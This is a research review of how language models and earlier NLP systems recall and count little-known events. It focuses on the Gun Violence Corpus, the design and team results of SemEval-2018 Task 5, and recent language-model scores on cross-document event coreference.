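| | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |

Letting the model reason before answering raised its recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3, which narrowed the gap to about 12 points. Any report of a score for rare facts therefore needs to include whether the model was allowed to reason. The facts all come from Wikipedia, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge, so even the rare ones are fairly prominent compared with most of what happens in the world.

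A small gap between popular and rare cases can mean that a model does poorly on both. Giordano and Razniewski prompted models for information about 600 subjects, 200 at each of three levels of popularity. DeepSeek V3.2's recall rose from 0.35 for the least popular group to 0.47 for the most popular, while Llama 4 Scout's was about 0.09 in every group. Reporting the gap without the scores for the rare and popular groups would make Llama look like the better model for rare subjects.

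Evaluators also need to decide which entities are rare for a model, but companies seldom disclose their training data. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) used the OLMo models, whose training data are open, and found that how often an entity appears in the data correlates strongly with its popularity on Wikipedia. Wikipedia page views are therefore a reasonable substitute when the data are closed, although different measures of rarity can still identify quite different entities as rare.

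Evaluations should also count wrong answers about rare subjects separately from refusals. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* reports that models asked about rare topics often produce fluent false statements instead of expressing uncertainty. A plain accuracy score treats wrong answers and refusals alike, but a wrong answer is usually worse for the person who asked.

Giving a model a text can greatly change its score. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier research in which models were unreliable when recalling little-known facts from memory, but looking the facts up worked. If a model scores low on questions about a little-known person without a text, that is therefore weak evidence about how well it would read a local news report about them.

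## How to build a test from little-known events

To test how well a system reads local news, a researcher needs many reports of similar incidents and a reliable record of which report describes which incident. Making that record takes the most work, because annotators usually start from the texts, mark every expression that refers to an event, and compare them with one another, within and across articles. The effort grows quadratically, since twice as many expressions make about four times as many pairs, although Vossen and colleagues call the growth exponential. This growth helps to explain why the nine event collections they list contain fewer than 4,000 articles in total.

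### Starting from a register of incidents

Their alternative, the data-to-text method, starts from a register of individual incidents that people have already compiled. Each record gives the date, the place and the people involved, and links to news reports. These links show which reports describe the same incident and which describe different ones, before anyone annotates the text. To add an incident, annotators read only the reports about it, so the work grows in proportion to the number of articles.

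A suitable register is large and open to everyone, defines each incident uniquely and consistently, and links its records to reports. The Gun Violence Archive, which records shootings in the United States, had about 231,000 incidents when the group surveyed it. Other registers cover aircraft accidents, fires, and railway accidents in Britain and Ireland since 1803. A simple query to Wikidata returns more than 70,000 crimes, explosions, elections and other events, although an event with a Wikidata entry is less likely to be obscure.

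The method assumes that a report deals mainly with the incident it is attached to. Vossen and colleagues could check this when they built the Gun Violence Corpus, a collection of 510 articles about 241 shootings. Two linguistics students marked 7,298 expressions in six weeks, at four to five minutes per article. For each expression, they chose an event type (such as firing a gun, hitting someone, injury or death) and the victims. The software then treated expressions with the same incident, type and victims as references to the same event.

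About 8% of the expressions referred to some other incident and another 4% to gun violence in general. The assumption is therefore mostly right, but a system that treats everything in an article as one incident will make mistakes. In the corpus, a word alone often didn't identify the event it referred to. "Shooting" was among the most common expressions for firing a gun, hitting someone and the incident as a whole, while "autopsy" and "mourn" could indicate a death without naming it.

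Both students annotated 25 of the articles, and their agreement was 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance, compared with 0.68 for ECB+. This is encouraging, but 25 articles is a small sample, and the students had an easier job than the ECB+ annotators because the register already showed which articles belonged together.

Vossen and colleagues say that the registers yield data with "extreme ambiguity and variation". Zhukova and colleagues measured high ambiguity in the Gun Violence Corpus, but their results don't support the claim of extreme variation. The corpus scores 1.94 for variety of phrasing, little more than the 1.50 for ECB+, while the two most varied collections score about 9. Reporters evidently describe shootings in a fairly fixed vocabulary.

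Zhukova and colleagues also tried a simple rule that treats expressions with the same main word as referring to the same event. It scored 52.6 on the Gun Violence Corpus and 60.9 on ECB+. But they applied it within subtopics, and the Gun Violence Corpus has 241 of these, evidently one for each incident. The rule was therefore never tested on expressions from different shootings, and it would probably score much lower across the whole corpus.

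### What SemEval-2018 Task 5 required

The group used the same registers for its shared task, in which systems answered questions such as how many killings happened in a given town in a given year. Postma and colleagues set five requirements for the data on each type of event, which go back to Postma, Ilievski and colleagues (2016), in *Moving away from semantic overfitting in disambiguation datasets*:

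1. The data contain many events of that type.
2. A single article refers to the same event several times.
3. Several articles, published on different dates, describe the same event.
4. The events are easy to confuse, because they share a word, a time, a place or a participant's name, or because writers use different words for the same event.
5. The events and people received little media coverage.

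Most of the articles came from the Gun Violence Archive. The group added reports of fires from the website FireRescue1 and a small number of business articles about people losing their jobs. These additions exploit the ambiguity of the English word "fire", which can refer to shooting a gun, dismissing a worker, or a burning house. The group also mixed in articles about shootings that were not in the archive, so that teams could not simply look up the answers in it.

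In the first of three subtasks, exactly one incident fitted the question, and the system had to find the articles about it. In the second, the system also had to count the incidents, and the answer could be zero. In the third, the question was how many people were killed, were injured or had some other role, so the system had to find the right incidents and then add up the people.

Each question combined one of four event types (killing, injuring, fire and job loss) with two of three properties (time, place and participant). The properties could be broad or narrow, such as a state or a city, or a year or a day. Questions identified the exact place, so "Wilmington" referred to one particular Wilmington. They identified people only by name, since almost none of them had an entry in any knowledge base.

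A program generated hundreds of thousands of possible questions from the combinations in the data. For each question, it listed the answer incidents, which met every condition, and the confusion incidents, which met only some. The group then discarded the easy questions. It preferred questions with many answer and confusion incidents, many articles about those incidents, article publication dates that were far apart, and ambiguous names.

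The paper illustrates this with the question of how many killing incidents happened in Columbus, Mississippi, in 2016. The articles describe six candidate shootings:

| Incident | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| One death in Columbus, Mississippi, in 2016 | Yes |
| Three deaths in Columbus, Mississippi, in 2016 | Yes |
| Six deaths in Columbus, Mississippi, in 2016 | Yes |
| One death in Columbus, Mississippi, in 2017 | No, wrong year |
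| No deaths in Columbus, Mississippi, in 2016 | No, wrong outcome |
| One injury in Columbus, Georgia, in 2016 | No, wrong place and outcome |

The answer is 3, but it would be 10 if the question were how many people died. A system that missed one of the three killings and included the one from 2017 would also answer 3, so the organisers scored the choice of articles separately from the number. They also scored event coreference between individual mentions of killings and injuries.

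### How the systems did

The test had 4,485 questions: 1,032 in the first subtask, 997 about numbers of incidents and 2,456 about numbers of participants. Although the test drew on three sources, only 109 of the counting questions concerned fires or job losses.

The organisers supplied a simple baseline program for comparison in the first two subtasks. It looked for articles published within the period in the question that contained a word for the event type and the name of the place or person. When counting, it assumed that every matching article described a different incident.

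Four teams took part. NewsReader was Vossen's own system, listed in the results tables as an organiser's entry. It turned each article into a graph of events, people, places and times, and compared the graphs to decide which articles described the same incident. KOI, from the team ID-DE, also built a database of incidents, but grouped articles by the similarity of their vocabulary and names. NAI-SEA, from Alibaba, matched articles to each question and then used a trained classifier to group them. FEUP, from the University of Porto, relied on word lists and on classifiers that recognised names.

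| System | Exact count, incidents | Exact count, participants | Article F1, incidents | Article F1, participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEUP | 26.4% | 30.4% | 30.5 | 26.8 |
| NewsReader | 21.9% | 21.1% | 36.9 | 26.8 |
| Baseline | 18.3% | – | 26.4 | – |
| NAI-SEA | 17.4% | 20.2% | 50.5 | 63.6 |
| KOI | 13.7% | 12.9% | 37.2 | 46.3 |

NAI-SEA was by far the best at finding articles but counted incidents slightly worse than the baseline, possibly because of its grouping step. In *NAI-SEA at SemEval-2018 Task 5*, Liu, Li and Si (2018) report that the classifier for this step scored 0.96 in their own trials, but they had trained and tested it on article pairs whose unrelated examples were drawn at random. Two random shootings usually differ in both place and date, unlike the shootings that the task's questions brought together.

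FEUP won both counting subtasks, although Abreu and Oliveira (2018) call their method for counting participants "relatively naive" in *FEUP at SemEval-2018 Task 5*. It took the number of victims from headlines alone. Its root mean square error for participants was 479, even though the largest true answer was 171. This measure weights large misses much more heavily than small ones. A single miss of about 23,700 among the 2,456 questions would produce the whole figure, so it doesn't show that FEUP was typically wrong by hundreds. A system that reads numbers off headlines could make such a miss by mistaking a reward for a number of victims.

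KOI had a lower error on participants than NAI-SEA, 7.9 compared with 13.5, but it answered only two thirds of the questions. Postma and colleagues name NAI-SEA as the system with the lowest error.

KOI's low rank in counting also had a trivial cause. It gave no answer when it found no matching incident, and the organisers counted that as wrong. *KOI at SemEval-2018 Task 5* (Mirza, Darari and Mahendra, 2018) reports that after the competition the team made it answer zero in such cases. The share of incident counts it got exactly right rose from 13.7% to 25.6%, which would have moved it from last place to second. A further version that identified dates better reached 27.4%, slightly above FEUP's winning score.

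That last version answered 96.3% of the incident questions correctly when the answer was zero and 18.9% when it was not. On the participant questions it scored 55.2% when the answer was zero, 11.9% when it was not, and 23.0% overall, which implies that about a quarter of these questions had the answer zero. A program that always answered zero would therefore have scored around 26%, more than any entrant except FEUP. The organisers had no baseline for this subtask, so the official results do not include a score for such a guess. This is a weakness in a test meant to defeat guessing, and the organisers would have exposed it if they had followed the group's own advice on entity linking and published the score of the simplest guess.

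Some correct answers were also accidental. Mirza and colleagues found that 40% of KOI's correct answers of zero for participants came from its failure to find the relevant articles. The scores for finding articles are therefore a better guide to how well a system understood the reports than the exact counts, which make more sense alongside those scores.

### Whether rarity made the task hard

Postma and colleagues conclude that more research is needed before systems can count events in sparse and ambiguous texts, and the results support this for the systems of 2018. But although the group designed the task to show how systems perform in the long tail, the low scores do not establish that rarity caused the difficulty.

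The main problem is that the task had no comparison group. Isolating the effect of rarity would require asking the same kinds of questions about well-known events, with similar numbers of articles and of incidents that could be confused with each other. It isn't obvious which set would be harder. A famous attack may have an entry in a knowledge base, but it also produces hundreds of reports, many with early death tolls that turn out to be wrong.

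The group also removed easy questions. That is a sensible way to build a demanding test, but the scores therefore do not estimate how often a system would answer an ordinary question about local news correctly. The same systems might have done much better on a random sample of the questions the program generated.

Several other skills affect the scores. One question asked which killing in May 2016 involved someone with the first name Deonta. Liu and colleagues describe two articles that belong to the answer. One, from June, names a Deonta among the men charged but does not give the date of the shooting. The other reports a suspect's arrest but does not mention Deonta. NAI-SEA found neither because it searched for an article with both the name and the date. A reader has to connect the two articles through other details they share, and would have to do so even if the case were famous.

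KOI often miscounted even when it had found exactly the right articles. It found the exact set for 7.7% of the incident questions with an answer above zero. On those, it counted the incidents correctly 61.8% of the time and usually counted too many when it was wrong. For questions about participants, it found the exact set 22.5% of the time and gave the right number on 34.3% of those. The questions for which it found the exact set were probably easier than average, so counting may have been an even larger obstacle on the others.

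The change of subject may also have mattered, because the trial data that teams used to develop their systems covered only gun violence. On the 79 questions about numbers of fires, the baseline scored 49.4%, higher than every team.

The design makes outside knowledge nearly useless. A system cannot look up the people in Wikipedia or assume that a "shooting" means the famous one, so it has to work from the reports. This makes the task a good test of reading, though it cannot measure how much worse systems read about obscure events than about famous ones.

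### Language models on the same material

No one appears to have published a rerun of SemEval-2018 Task 5 with a current language model, or any 2025 or 2026 score for counting incidents across news reports in this way. Access is not the obstacle, since Postma and colleagues set no end date for entries after the competition, and their page still listed that phase as open in November 2025.

The closest results are for event coreference on the Gun Violence Corpus. *Argument-Centric Causal Intervention Method for Mitigating Bias in Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution* (2025) compares two language models that received only instructions with systems trained for the task. The scores are CoNLL F1, the average of three standard coreference measures.

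| System | ECB+ | Gun Violence Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Best trained system on the Gun Violence Corpus | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Llama | 76.6 | 60.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 79.2 | 55.8 |

The trained system did almost equally well on ECB+ and the Gun Violence Corpus, while the language models scored 17 and 23 points lower on the Gun Violence Corpus. Their main error was merging different events. On one of the three measures, Llama found 90% of the expressions that belonged together, but only 38% of those it grouped together did belong together. On ECB+, which has fewer similar events to confuse, the second figure was 73%.

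Vossen's group would have predicted this pattern, but the experiment put the language models at a disadvantage. They received two sentences at a time, each with one marked expression, and had to decide whether both referred to the same event, though the date and place of a shooting are often in another sentence. A few wrong matches can also join two large groups, which multiplies the errors. Both models are also old. Word sense disambiguation improved so much between the systems of 2016 and GPT-5.5 that the two models' scores are a poor guide to how a model of late 2026 would do with the full articles. In one respect the experiment was easier than real use, since all the systems received the event expressions already marked.

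*Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (2025) also reports that trained systems led. On the English collection GUM, the best of them scored 76.1, while a system based on a language model scored 58.7. The competition did not test event coreference across documents, so its results bear only indirectly on counting shootings.

Recent projects face the same problem of deciding which reports belong together. *RiskNet* (2026) groups news about AI incidents by retrieving similar articles, predicting whether each pair describes one incident, and then forming groups conservatively. Conservative grouping helps avoid the kind of merging that lowered Llama's score. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) starts from known disasters and attacks, much as the data-to-text method does, and finds the articles about each. It reports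 precision and recall for each event and counts the articles about each disaster, so the same approach could provide the missing comparison between famous and little-known events.

A rerun of the 2018 task would need new articles, because the old ones have been online for years and a current model may have been trained on them and on the archive's records. *Can Structural Cues Save LLMs?* (2026), which tests language models on streams of news about several events at once, reduces this risk by using stories from 2025, most of them later than the models' training data. Someone repeating the 2018 task could do the same with recent shootings or fires, using the code Postma and colleagues have published for collecting the incidents and composing the questions.
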